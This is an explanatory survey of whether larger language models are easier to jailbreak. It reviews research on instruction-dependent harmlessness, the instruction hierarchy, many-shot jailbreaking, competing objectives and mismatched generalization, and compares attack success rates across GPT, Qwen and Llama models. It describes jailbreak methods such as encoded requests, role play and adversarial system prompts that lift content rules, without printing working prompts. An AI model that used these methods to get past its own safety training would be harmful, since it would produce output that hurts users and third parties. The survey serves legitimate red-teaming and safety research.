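# Instruction-dependent harmlessness and the vulnerability of larger language models to jailbreaks

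## What it means for harmlessness to depend on instructions

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its size is the number of its parameters, the values it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers use "harmlessness" for a model's tendency to avoid harmful output by refusing, correcting itself or answering safely. In some experiments larger models have avoided harmful output better than smaller ones, and one explanation is that they follow instructions more closely and understand social norms better. But people who want harmful output also write instructions, so the same abilities might make a larger model easier to misuse.

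### How a model comes to refuse

Developers train a model in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they first pretrain it on enormous amounts of data, which gives it broad knowledge and produces a "base model". A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with suitable answers. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) attributes the ability to follow instructions to this stage, but notes that there is no conclusive evidence of how models acquire it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then rewards the model for answers that people prefer.

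Safety training is any training after pretraining that makes harmful answers less likely. It changes the same parameters as the rest of training, so a single model has knowledge from pretraining, a tendency to follow instructions and a tendency to refuse some of them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes many failures of safety training to conflicts among the objectives of pretraining, instruction following and safety training.

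Once the model is in use, it responds to the text it is given, called its context. The context usually begins with a system prompt, in which the developer or the company running the service sets out the model's role and rules. After that, it contains the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of any tools, such as a web search. A model can also learn a task from examples in its context, without any change to its parameters. For example, if it is given a few film reviews, each with a one-word verdict, it will supply the verdict for the next review. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each example a "shot".

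A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks add instructions that compete with safety, while many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the attacker rewrites a refused request and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, so an answer can count as a success even if it is too inaccurate to help a criminal.

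### Harmless when told, or harmless regardless

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) uses the term "helpful-only" for a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. If a company gives such a model a system prompt that forbids harmful answers, the model may behave well as long as it follows the prompt. If someone deletes the prompt, or adds other text that outweighs it, nothing else prevents the model from giving harmful answers.

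At the other extreme, a developer could keep all material on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data. The model then could not explain the subject, whatever the prompt asked, unless the prompt supplied the knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds this kind of filtering promising, though apparently more so for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. That makes sense, since a narrow behaviour such as insulting someone takes no specialist knowledge.

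Real models fall between these two extremes. Safety training changes a model's parameters, so the model will usually still refuse harmful requests when the system prompt is empty. But the norms it has learned still depend on context. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that repeated instructions to self-correct activate moral concepts inside the model. If they are right, the norm comes from training and the prompt activates it.

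Some of this dependence is deliberate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for model behaviour, separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The model should generally write a mocking "roast" for a user who asks for one, despite a default against abuse, but it should not help a user make a bomb. The October 2025 version of the rules has the same structure, in that the model should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safe alternative (OpenAI, 2025).

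The hard rules would be unconditional if training produced exactly what the document describes, but OpenAI says that it does not. A model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. So even a rule that nobody is allowed to override is only a trained tendency in the model, which some contexts may weaken.

"Instruction-conditional harmlessness" is the part of a model's harmlessness that changes with the instructions or norms active in the context. The term is a descriptive label, not an established one. This dependence is a matter of degree, measured by how much the rate of harmful answers changes when the surrounding text changes.

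### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting larger models to be easier to jailbreak runs as follows.

1. Larger models follow instructions and apply social norms better than smaller ones.
2. Part of their harmlessness rests on those abilities.
3. An attacker writes into the same prompt that carries the instructions and cues for safe behaviour.
4. Larger models are therefore more exposed to attacks through the prompt.

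If larger models are better at following instructions and norms, this should show in a series of models that differ only in size. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) reported a pattern of this kind in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, with the ability to avoid harm on instruction appearing at 22 billion parameters. The case for size would be weaker if better training let small models catch up, and there are signs that it does. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* disputes the threshold, and *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) cites work in which a model of 3.8 billion parameters managed the task after effective safety training. Size may still help when the training is the same, but a model does not need 22 billion parameters to avoid harm on instruction.

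Researchers can test whether a model's harmlessness depends on following instructions by keeping the model fixed and changing the instruction. Removing or reversing the safety instruction is more informative than showing that a request to avoid harm lowers harmful output, because much of the model's harmlessness may not have depended on that request. If harmful output rises when the instruction is removed or reversed, and rises more in larger models, the result supports the second step. If the rate of harmful output barely changes whatever the prompt asks, the harmlessness has some other source.

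Attackers and developers effectively share a prompt. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks messages by privilege, with the system prompt above the user, the user above the conversation history, and the history above tool output. The model itself has to apply this ranking and work out which text counts as an instruction. In the paper's example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside an organisation. The same incoming email is just something to read in one conversation, but an implied request to disclose those details in another.

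*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of its day to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges, and proposed training them to defer to the higher-ranked source. Developers have since adopted such training. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly describes a jailbreak as a user's attempt to override the system's instruction to be safe. If models ranked sources reliably, it would matter much less that the safety instruction and the user's request share a prompt. It would also matter less if a filter outside the model caught what got through. The ranking is not yet reliable. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can still give the user's request so much weight that it dominates the safety constraint.

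Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Getting better at following instructions includes getting better at following the one about whose instructions count. A larger model may also detect a manipulative request that a smaller one misses. However, a small model can resist an attack simply because it cannot understand it, as Wei and colleagues saw with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The conclusion therefore depends on whether susceptibility to the attacker's text grows faster with model size than adherence to the safety norm does, which cannot be settled by reasoning alone.

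Testing the same attacks on models of several sizes, all trained by one recipe, could settle whether larger models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Success rates that rose with model size would support that conclusion, while flat or falling rates would count against it. If the trend appeared for only some kinds of attack, the argument would apply only to those. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that many-shot jailbreaking tended to be more effective on larger models in the Claude 2.0 family.

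### Three quantities and two measures

"More exposed" can refer to any of three things:

- the rate of harmful answers when nobody is attacking;
- how fast that rate rises as an attack gets longer;
- the rate under a realistic attack, given the prompt length, the number of attempts and the outside filters that an attacker would actually face.

A model can improve on one of these while getting worse on another, and much of the apparent disagreement about the effect of model size comes from comparing results for different ones.

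Researchers mostly use two measures. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. Negative log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer, with the sign reversed. More probable answers score lower, so an answer with a probability of 1% scores 4.6, one with 50% scores 0.7, and a certain answer scores zero. Anil and colleagues explain that the second measure registers changes while successes are still very rare. If an attack raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 attempts will usually show no successes either way, but the negative log-likelihood falls from 9.2 to 6.9.

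An invented example shows how the three quantities can diverge. Two models are asked a harmful yes-or-no question. The harmful answer is a single word, so its probability is also the expected success rate of one attempt. The attack puts n examples, or shots, into the prompt, and the answer's negative log-likelihood follows a power law, C × n^(−α). Anil and colleagues fitted curves of this form, with an added constant that is zero here. The intercept C measures how improbable the harmful answer is with few shots, and the exponent α measures how fast more shots make it probable. The smaller model has C = 4 and α = 0.25, and the larger one has C = 6 and α = 0.5.

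| Shots in the prompt | Smaller model: negative log-likelihood | Smaller model: success rate | Larger model: negative log-likelihood | Larger model: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.8% | 6.00 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 2.83 | 5.9% | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 2.00 | 14% | 1.50 | 22% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.38 | 69% |

With one shot, the larger model is about seven times safer. The curves cross at roughly five shots, and at 256 the larger model gives the harmful answer almost twice as often. Someone who tested only short prompts would therefore call it the safer model. Someone who compared only exponents would call it more vulnerable because its curve is steeper, but it would still be the slightly safer choice for a service that cut prompts off at four shots.

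Negative log-likelihood is harder to interpret for answers longer than a word, as most real answers are, because it measures the probability of one particular wording. A 50-word answer in which every word had a probability of one half would score about 35, which looks extremely improbable, yet the model might readily comply in other words. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) therefore treats the measure as a proxy for success. The measure is useful for tracking how an attack gains strength within one test, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a model will do harm.

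Attack success rates can mislead when attacks are given different numbers of attempts, one of several problems that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. One published comparison scored an attack at 89% using the best of 392 answers per request, and another at 31% using one answer per request.

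Errors by the judge, usually itself a model, that decides which answers count as harmful can also distort results. In a constructed example, two systems that each give harmful answers exactly half the time are scored at 46% and 60%, only because the judge errs differently on each. If a judge's errors varied with model size, the results could show a trend even if the models' true rates of harmful answers did not change with size.

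### Why size has to stand alone

Size, capability, recency and strength of defenses are separate properties, but released models tend to differ in several of them at once. A small model can be capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger and usually larger one. Companies also don't always disclose the size of their proprietary models.

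Safety effort can affect a model's robustness to jailbreaks far more than other factors do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across requests about biological misuse on the first system, and more than seven hours on the second. The institute links such progress to additional layers of safeguards. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, said the trend slightly favoured more capable models and credited the large gains to targeted investment.

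Those figures concern capability, and they come from models whose developers put very different amounts of effort into defence. They don't show what would happen if a developer enlarged one model and kept its training recipe the same. Testing that requires varying the parameter count while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

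## Experiments where instructions lower or raise harmful output

In 2023 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic used RLHF to train language models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, to be helpful assistants. They used the same human feedback data for all of them. They saved copies of each model after 50 steps of RLHF and after every 100 steps up to 1,000, so they could vary model size and the amount of training separately.

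The experiments measured stereotyping and discrimination, not responses to requests that the models had learned to refuse. The team posed each question in three ways: on its own, with an added instruction to avoid bias, and with that instruction plus a request to reason in writing about how to avoid bias before answering. The team did not define bias for the models or tell them how their answers would be scored, so any improvement had to come from what the models had already learned.

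### Bias questions

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) has 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine social dimensions, such as age, religion and disability. In one question, the text states only that a grandfather and his grandson were trying to book a cab, and the model must choose who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks the grandfather is probably relying on a stereotype. The bias score is 1 if every answer that names a person fits the stereotype, −1 if every such answer goes against it, and 0 if the answers lean neither way.

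With only the question in the prompt, and after 800 steps of RLHF, the score stayed at or near zero until the models reached 22 billion parameters. In larger models it rose abruptly, to a maximum of about 0.20. Adding the instruction reversed that trend, cutting the score at 175 billion parameters by about 43%, or by about 84% when the model also reasoned in writing. From a starting score of 0.20, these cuts would leave about 0.11 and 0.03.

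The small models' low bias scores do not mean they were fairer in any useful sense. Accuracy on these questions rose with size in all three conditions, so the small models were often wrong, but their wrong answers favoured neither group. This also complicates the claim that the ability to self-correct "emerges" at 22 billion parameters, because on BBQ there is no bias to correct until about that size.

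More RLHF lowered the bias of the largest model in every condition, and most of all with the plain instruction. Ganguli and colleagues think this is because RLHF makes models more likely to follow instructions. However, bias scores for gender identity, race and sexual orientation were fairly low even when the prompt contained only the question and no instruction. They speculate that people attacked the models on those subjects more often while the company was collecting training data. If they are right, training had already reduced bias on those subjects, and the instruction mainly reduced it on the others.

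When the text did contain the answer, the models were most accurate with the question alone and least accurate with the instruction and reasoning, although accuracy stayed high throughout. Part of the drop in bias may therefore come from a greater tendency to answer "unknown". *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this objection further. It reports that on another benchmark, StereoSet, prompts against bias lowered models' stereotype scores but substantially worsened their language modelling scores. It describes the models' abstentions as evasion, not real mitigation. Abstaining is the correct response to BBQ's ambiguous questions, so the objection does not overturn the result there, but it makes it harder to conclude that the models understood the norm.

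### Law school admissions

The discrimination test used survey data on 27,000 American law students. In each prompt, a law professor describes an applicant's race, sex, exam score and grades, and asks whether to admit the person to a class. The test measures the probability the model assigns to "yes" when the applicant is Black, minus the probability it assigns when the same applicant is white.

The paper's figures for this test seem to contradict each other because they come from different models. The figures in the introduction are for the 175-billion-parameter model, while those in the main comparison by size are for the 52-billion-parameter model.

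| Parameters | RLHF steps | Condition | Black minus white, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion | 800 | Question alone | about −15 |
| 52 billion | 800 | Instruction | about +5 |
| 175 billion | 800 | Question alone | −3 |
| 175 billion | 800 | Instruction and reasoning | +7 |
| 175 billion | 50 | Instruction | −15 |
| 175 billion | 50 | Instruction and reasoning | about −5 |
| 175 billion | 200 | Instruction and reasoning | about 0 |
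| 175 billion | 600 | Instruction | about 0 |
| 175 billion | 1,000 | Instruction | +10 |

Below 52 billion parameters, the models treated Black and white applicants about equally with or without the instruction, so the effect starts at a larger size here than the 22 billion given in the paper's abstract. The bias without the instruction is also greater at 52 billion than at 175 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that discrimination increases with size.

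The instruction told the model that race should play no part in the decision, yet with enough RLHF training the largest model favoured Black applicants by 10 points. According to the paper, this may be desirable in some contexts, such as correcting for historical injustice, but it is not what the professor asked for. The instruction shifted the model's decisions in a particular direction, and the size of the shift depended on the amount of RLHF.

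### Pronouns

The pronoun experiment is the most relevant to jailbreaks because the team gave the same models instructions with opposite aims. The Winogender benchmark consists of sentences about people in 60 occupations, each with a pronoun missing. In one, a nurse tells a patient that the nurse's shift is about to end. For each occupation, the team compared how readily a model chose a female pronoun with the share of women in that occupation, according to US labour statistics. A correlation of 1 means the model's choices follow the statistics perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

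Without any instruction, the correlation between the models' use of female pronouns for an occupation and the share of women in it was between 0.5 and 0.6 at every model size. An instruction to avoid gender stereotypes lowered it, but only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When the largest model also reasoned in writing, it mostly used "their" and otherwise chose between male and female pronouns roughly at random, so the correlation fell to about zero. An instruction to match the labour statistics instead raised the largest model's correlation to nearly 1. These effects appeared after only 50 steps of RLHF, and further training had no clear effect on the correlation.

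Because the starting point was the same at every size, this is also cleaner evidence than BBQ of an effect of size. The larger the model, the further a sentence could move it, either away from the statistics or towards them. Ganguli and colleagues describe the larger models as "increasingly corrigible", or easier to steer. They warn that their simple techniques "can be inverted to create unethical outputs", but they did not test this.

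The experiment did not test a jailbreak. Choosing pronouns that reflect real employment is not clearly harmful, and the authors take no position on which behaviour is better. The instruction to match the statistics also gave the percentage for each occupation, so the model only had to comply and did not need to know the figures itself. The team had trained these models to be helpful, so the instruction had no learned refusal to overcome. The result shows that larger models were easier to steer, but it does not show that steering can defeat safety training.

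### Reversing the instruction

*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) describes the reversed experiment, run on seven models: GPT-2 with 355 million and 774 million parameters, OLMo with 1 billion, Phi-3 with 3.8 billion, and Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion. The models answered the pronoun questions and some of the BBQ questions, first with no instruction, then with an instruction to avoid bias, and finally with an instruction to be biased.

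The instruction to avoid bias improved the results of every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters. Phi-3 did better on BBQ than all three Llama 2 models, with or without the instruction, which the authors attribute to its safety training.

Size mattered more when the instruction was vague. All models with at least 3.8 billion parameters scored perfectly when told exactly which pronoun to use. When asked more generally to avoid gender stereotypes about an occupation, the 70-billion-parameter model scored almost perfectly. This supports the idea that larger models need less help to work out what a norm implies.

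The instruction to be biased had more erratic effects, and no model reliably refused it. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 did worse on every task than they did without an instruction. The 13-billion version did worse on pronouns but better on questions about religion and physical appearance, which is consistent with detecting and resisting the request. Phi-3 did better on pronouns but worse on religion and appearance.

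Obedience to bad instructions did not simply grow with size among the Llama 2 models, since the result for the 13-billion-parameter model did not fall between those for the smaller and larger ones. But three models are very few, and the researchers compressed the 70-billion-parameter one to save memory, which may have changed its answers. The other four models come from different families with different training, so they add little to the comparison of sizes. The experiment does establish that some models become more or less fair depending on which they are asked to be.

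### Whether models recognise what they correct

An instruction to avoid bias might work even if the model understands little about the norm behind it. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for this understanding.

The models' answers improved over repeated rounds of instruction. Mistral-7B's accuracy on BBQ's questions about age rose from 59% to 87%, and to 99% when it also reasoned in writing. The researchers then asked the models to name the group that a question stereotyped. For four of the six kinds of bias examined in Mistral-7B, it did this worse with the self-correction text in its context than without it. In a similar test on toxic language, the model had to pick the less toxic of two of its own replies. It succeeded less often than it had in making its replies less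 toxic.

The paper concludes that moral self-correction is not innate and probably rests on shallow associations. The evidence fits that conclusion, but all three models had far fewer than 22 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether larger models recognise what they are correcting. A model might also be bad at naming stereotyped groups for reasons that have little to do with moral understanding.

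Later work examined how the instructions work. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, traced moral self-correction to shortcuts in the fine-tuning text, and found that these shortcuts made it harder to improve self-correction and self-diagnosis together. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the internal activity of six models and found that the instruction shifted it along particular directions. Adding the same shift artificially could change behaviour more than the written instruction did.

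Liu and colleagues take a more favourable view of self-correction in their 2025 paper on convergence. When they repeated the instruction over several rounds, the model became less uncertain and its performance stabilised. This makes self-correction more predictable, but it still depends on the prompt.

### Replications on newer models

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent replication of the effect of model size. It compares four prompting methods for reducing bias with several methods that use further training. The score is the share of answers that do not follow the stereotype. On BBQ, the prompts offered only the two groups as options, so a model choosing at random would score about 50%.

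Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 44% with no instruction about bias, 47% with a warning about it and 87% when told to reason step by step about avoiding it. GPT-4o mini scored 47%, 57% and 92% under the same conditions. As in 2023, asking for reasoning helped much more than the instruction alone. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the average score rose steadily with size under the prompting methods but stayed about level with further training against bias.

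In 2025, prompts against bias were still more effective on larger models, at least in one model family. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of a prompt because they know more and reason better. They also cite research in which models favored text in the prompt over conflicting knowledge in their parameters. If that is why an instruction to avoid bias can override a learned stereotype, a hostile instruction might also override learned caution, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

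A smaller comparison found no such trend. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) asked three models to remove the bias from their answers by answering again. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ended up more biased on average than a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. But the DeepSeek model was also more biased than Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion parameters but was trained differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

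Instructions against bias can also fail without an attack. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on hiring decisions. Simple instructions that had removed demographic bias in earlier, controlled tests failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the problem was not limited to small or old systems.

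Karvonen and Marks got more robust results by finding the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender and neutralising them while the model ran, which reduced bias in every setting they tried. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise found no prompting method that consistently kept bias from carrying over across models. The rest of a prompt can weaken the protective text in it, which is also a problem when warnings are used to defend against many-shot jailbreaking.

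### When the instructions are hostile

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 respond to instructions that encourage harmful output. In one experiment, the models continued 1,200 toxic and 1,200 nontoxic unfinished sentences, with either an ordinary system prompt or an adversarial one that lifted the content rules and encouraged offensive language. In the adversarial condition, the user's message repeated the encouragement.

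Each model wrote 25 continuations of every sentence, and an automated tool scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the average score of each sentence's most toxic continuation, and the share of sentences with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. The GPT-3 models, which had neither instruction tuning nor RLHF, received no system prompt.

| Model | System prompt | Worst score, toxic sentences | Worst score, non-toxic sentences | Any toxic continuation, toxic sentences | Any toxic continuation, non-toxic sentences |
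|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, three sizes | None | 0.84–0.85 | 0.41–0.43 | 100% | 26–31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.13 | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.11 | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Adversarial | 0.86 | 0.76 | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Adversarial | 0.94 | 0.91 | 100% | 100% |

The three GPT-3 models range from about 300 million to 175 billion parameters, but their toxicity is almost identical, so size alone made little difference before instruction training. Training made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 far less toxic under the ordinary prompt, but under the adversarial prompt, which is only a few sentences long, they were much more toxic than GPT-3 on the non-toxic sentences.

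GPT-4 was about as safe as GPT-3.5 under the ordinary prompt and somewhat worse under the adversarial one. The gap is clearer in the worst scores than in the percentages, which are close to 100% for both models. GPT-4 was again more toxic on average across 33 different system prompts written by the researchers. Plain instructions led to more toxicity than elaborate scenarios, perhaps because the models followed long, intricate prompts less reliably.

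The difference was larger for stereotypes. The models had to agree or disagree with 1,152 statements about social groups, 25 times each. A system prompt that permitted offensive answers without singling out a group raised the rate of agreement by only 0.8 percentage points in GPT-3.5 and 5.7 in GPT-4. When the prompt encouraged bias against the particular group in the statement, agreement rose by a further 34.6 points in GPT-3.5 and 53.5 in GPT-4.

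Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did worse because it "follows the misleading instructions more precisely". The result would also fit an explanation by competing objectives, in which obedience conflicts with safety training. Some of their other results also point towards instruction following. GPT-4 was easier than GPT-3.5 to persuade to misjudge immoral acts, but it was more resistant to texts that people had subtly altered to cause errors and less affected by misleading correlations in the examples it saw. An exception to this pattern is that GPT-4 was more vulnerable to examples that tied a trigger word to a wrong answer, although these contained no explicit harmful instruction.

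The researchers did not test whether how closely each model followed harmless instructions predicted its toxicity, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. The role of size is even less certain. They put GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters and call GPT-4 significantly larger, but OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. The two models also differed in their training, and the researchers mention concerns that system prompts had little effect on GPT-3.5. Repeating the instruction in the user's message reduces that problem but does not remove it.

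Comparing two such models can show that the one that is safer under ordinary conditions is not always safer under attack, but it cannot establish a trend with size or separate the effect of size from that of training.

### The same test within one family

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, whose sizes are public, on the toxic sentences from *DecodingTrust*. They were studying how training models to reason affects them, but their figures for the original models also allow a comparison by size. They added a third kind of system prompt, which forbade toxic output. The scores below are average toxicity as a percentage, so they are not comparable with the worst scores above.

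| Model | Parameters | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt | Prompt forbidding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 11.9 | 27.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 32.6 | 57.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 27.4 | 57.7 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 8.6 | 20.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 8.1 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Measured in points, larger models in the Qwen2.5 family responded more to both kinds of instruction. Forbidding toxicity lowered the toxicity score by about 1, 5 and 9 points as size increased, and encouraging it raised the score by about 16, 25 and 30 points. This would be expected if the same ability made models easier to protect and easier to misuse. But relative to the ordinary score, the adversarial prompt had its largest effect on the smallest model, whose toxicity it more than doubled. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also reached almost the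 same toxicity under attack.

The largest model gave the fewest stereotyped answers under the ordinary prompt but by far the most under a prompt that encouraged bias against a particular group. Under the ordinary prompt, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 16% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters to zero in the one with 14 billion. Under the biased prompt, it was 5% in the smallest model, 1% in the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 65% at 14 billion. A jump at a single size is weak evidence for a general trend, especially since the share was still only 1% at 7 billion.

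Llama 3.1 shows how much the outcome depends on training and on the kind of harm. Its toxicity did not rise under the adversarial prompt, but it gave stereotyped answers 79% of the time when the prompt targeted a group. DeepSeek trained a version of the same size, 8 billion parameters, to imitate a stronger reasoning model. That version's toxicity was 50% under the adversarial prompt, and it gave stereotyped answers 22% of the time under the targeted prompt.

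Training can also make a model less responsive to instructions without making it safer. After fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 40% for toxicity under the ordinary prompt. The adversarial prompt raised the score only to 43%, and the prompt that forbade toxic output did not lower it (41%).

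## Theories of why larger models might be easier to mislead through the prompt

Experiments show that safety-trained models sometimes follow hostile instructions, but not why they do so or whether larger models should do so more readily. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They expected competing objectives to persist at any model size, and thought mismatched generalization might get worse as models grew.

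### Competing objectives

For most inputs, a single answer can continue the text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. An attack based on competing objectives uses an input for which no answer can do all three. A refusal would then disobey a harmless-looking instruction or be an improbable continuation of the text.

Wei and colleagues suggest that such attacks work in two steps. First, the model obeys the harmless-looking instruction because its training penalised it for refusing harmless requests. Then it continues cooperatively because a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the answer it has started. They tested this on GPT-4 by changing only the added instruction. One attack succeeded on 22% of harmful requests, but on only 6% when they replaced its instruction with a neutral one. Another succeeded on 25%, but on none when they reversed its rules.

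The conflict is part of what developers train the model to maximise. The paper's example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds. Its RLHF stage maximised, roughly,

reward − a × (divergence from the earlier model) + b × (log-likelihood of pretraining text).

The reward reflects what people prefer, including safe answers. The other two terms keep the model close to what it had already learned, which preserves its fluency and abilities. So even safety training trades some safety for the other goals.

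If b is zero, the best possible model's odds of giving a harmful answer over a safe one are the earlier model's odds multiplied by e^(−g/a), where g is the extra reward for the safe answer. A g of 6.9a cuts the odds by a factor of 1,000, but no finite g cuts them to zero.

This formula doesn't include model size, so Wei and colleagues expect the conflict to persist as models get larger. They add that the same attack principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, although particular prompts needed changes. They suggest that developers might have to build human values into pretraining to remove the conflict.

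This argument supports the claim that large models will stay vulnerable, but not the claim that they will be more vulnerable than small ones.

### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to understand a kind of input without being trained to refuse harmful requests in it. For example, a large model learns common encodings from its pretraining data, but its safety training probably includes few harmful requests written in them.

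Larger models may be easier to mislead because they understand more kinds of input, any of which safety training may have missed. GPT-4, for instance, could not reliably follow requests in one simple cipher, but Wei and colleagues thought that its successor might. They also warn that the number of possible attacks may grow combinatorially, because attackers can mix different kinds of input.

The argument assumes that safety training falls behind the model's abilities, but the gap need not widen if developers extend the training as fast as those abilities grow. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model can't recognise a harmful request that only the stronger model can read, and human reviewers may have the same problem. The researchers also expected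 attackers to use models to find weaknesses in their own safeguards, and they partly automated some of their own attacks this way.

Safety mechanisms may not need to be as capable as the model they protect. A less capable filter could reject anything it cannot read, although this would turn away some legitimate users. Training against a known type of attack can also work. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from April 2023, had apparently been trained against harmful role play. Three of four popular role-play attacks never succeeded on it, and the fourth succeeded on 9% of requests. But under two of the four, it also failed to answer a harmless control question, and for every harmful request, at least one attack outside these four worked.

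A difference in ability can also work against the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that the attacks' success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a control with no attack, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They labelled each answer by hand as harmful and on topic, a refusal, or unclear. Each request accounts for about 3 percentage points of a method's results.

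| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmful | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unclear | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Encoded request | 3% | 91% | 34% | 0% |
| The three most complex attacks | 0–3% | 97–100% | 56–94% | 3–19% |
| A few harmful examples in the prompt | 6% | 0% | 53% | 6% |
| Instructions that make refusal awkward (two attacks) | 28% | 0% | 22–25% | 0–3% |
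| Popular role-play attack | 97% | 0% | 75% | 6% |
| Hostile persona in the system prompt | 88% | 3% | 53% | 0% |
| Same persona in the user's message | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mismatched generalization explains the encoded and complex attacks well. They failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not process them, and it also failed on a harmless question in the same form. GPT-4 could process more of these prompts, so more of the attacks could work on it.

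The attacks that relied most purely on competing objectives succeeded about equally often on both models, while role play and the hostile persona worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results are consistent with the conflict between objectives persisting as models get larger, but not with it growing.

The results of the attack with harmful examples are harder to explain by comprehension. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 94% of the requests and answered the harmless control question correctly, yet GPT-4 gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. This could mean that GPT-4 learned more from the examples, but this is only one attack, and the attack combined the examples with other techniques.

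Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 cannot isolate the effect of size, because their safety training also differed. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. But for every request, at least one of the attacks worked on each model, so an attacker free to choose among them would have seen no difference.

The results for the system prompt seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found GPT-4 somewhat more toxic than GPT-3.5 under adversarial system prompts. But Wang and colleagues scored the toxicity of the models' sentence continuations, whereas Wei and colleagues counted answers to requests that the models had learned to refuse. Half of those requests came from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, so OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 especially well to refuse similar ones. The wording of the system prompts also differed, and Wei and colleagues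 tried only one.

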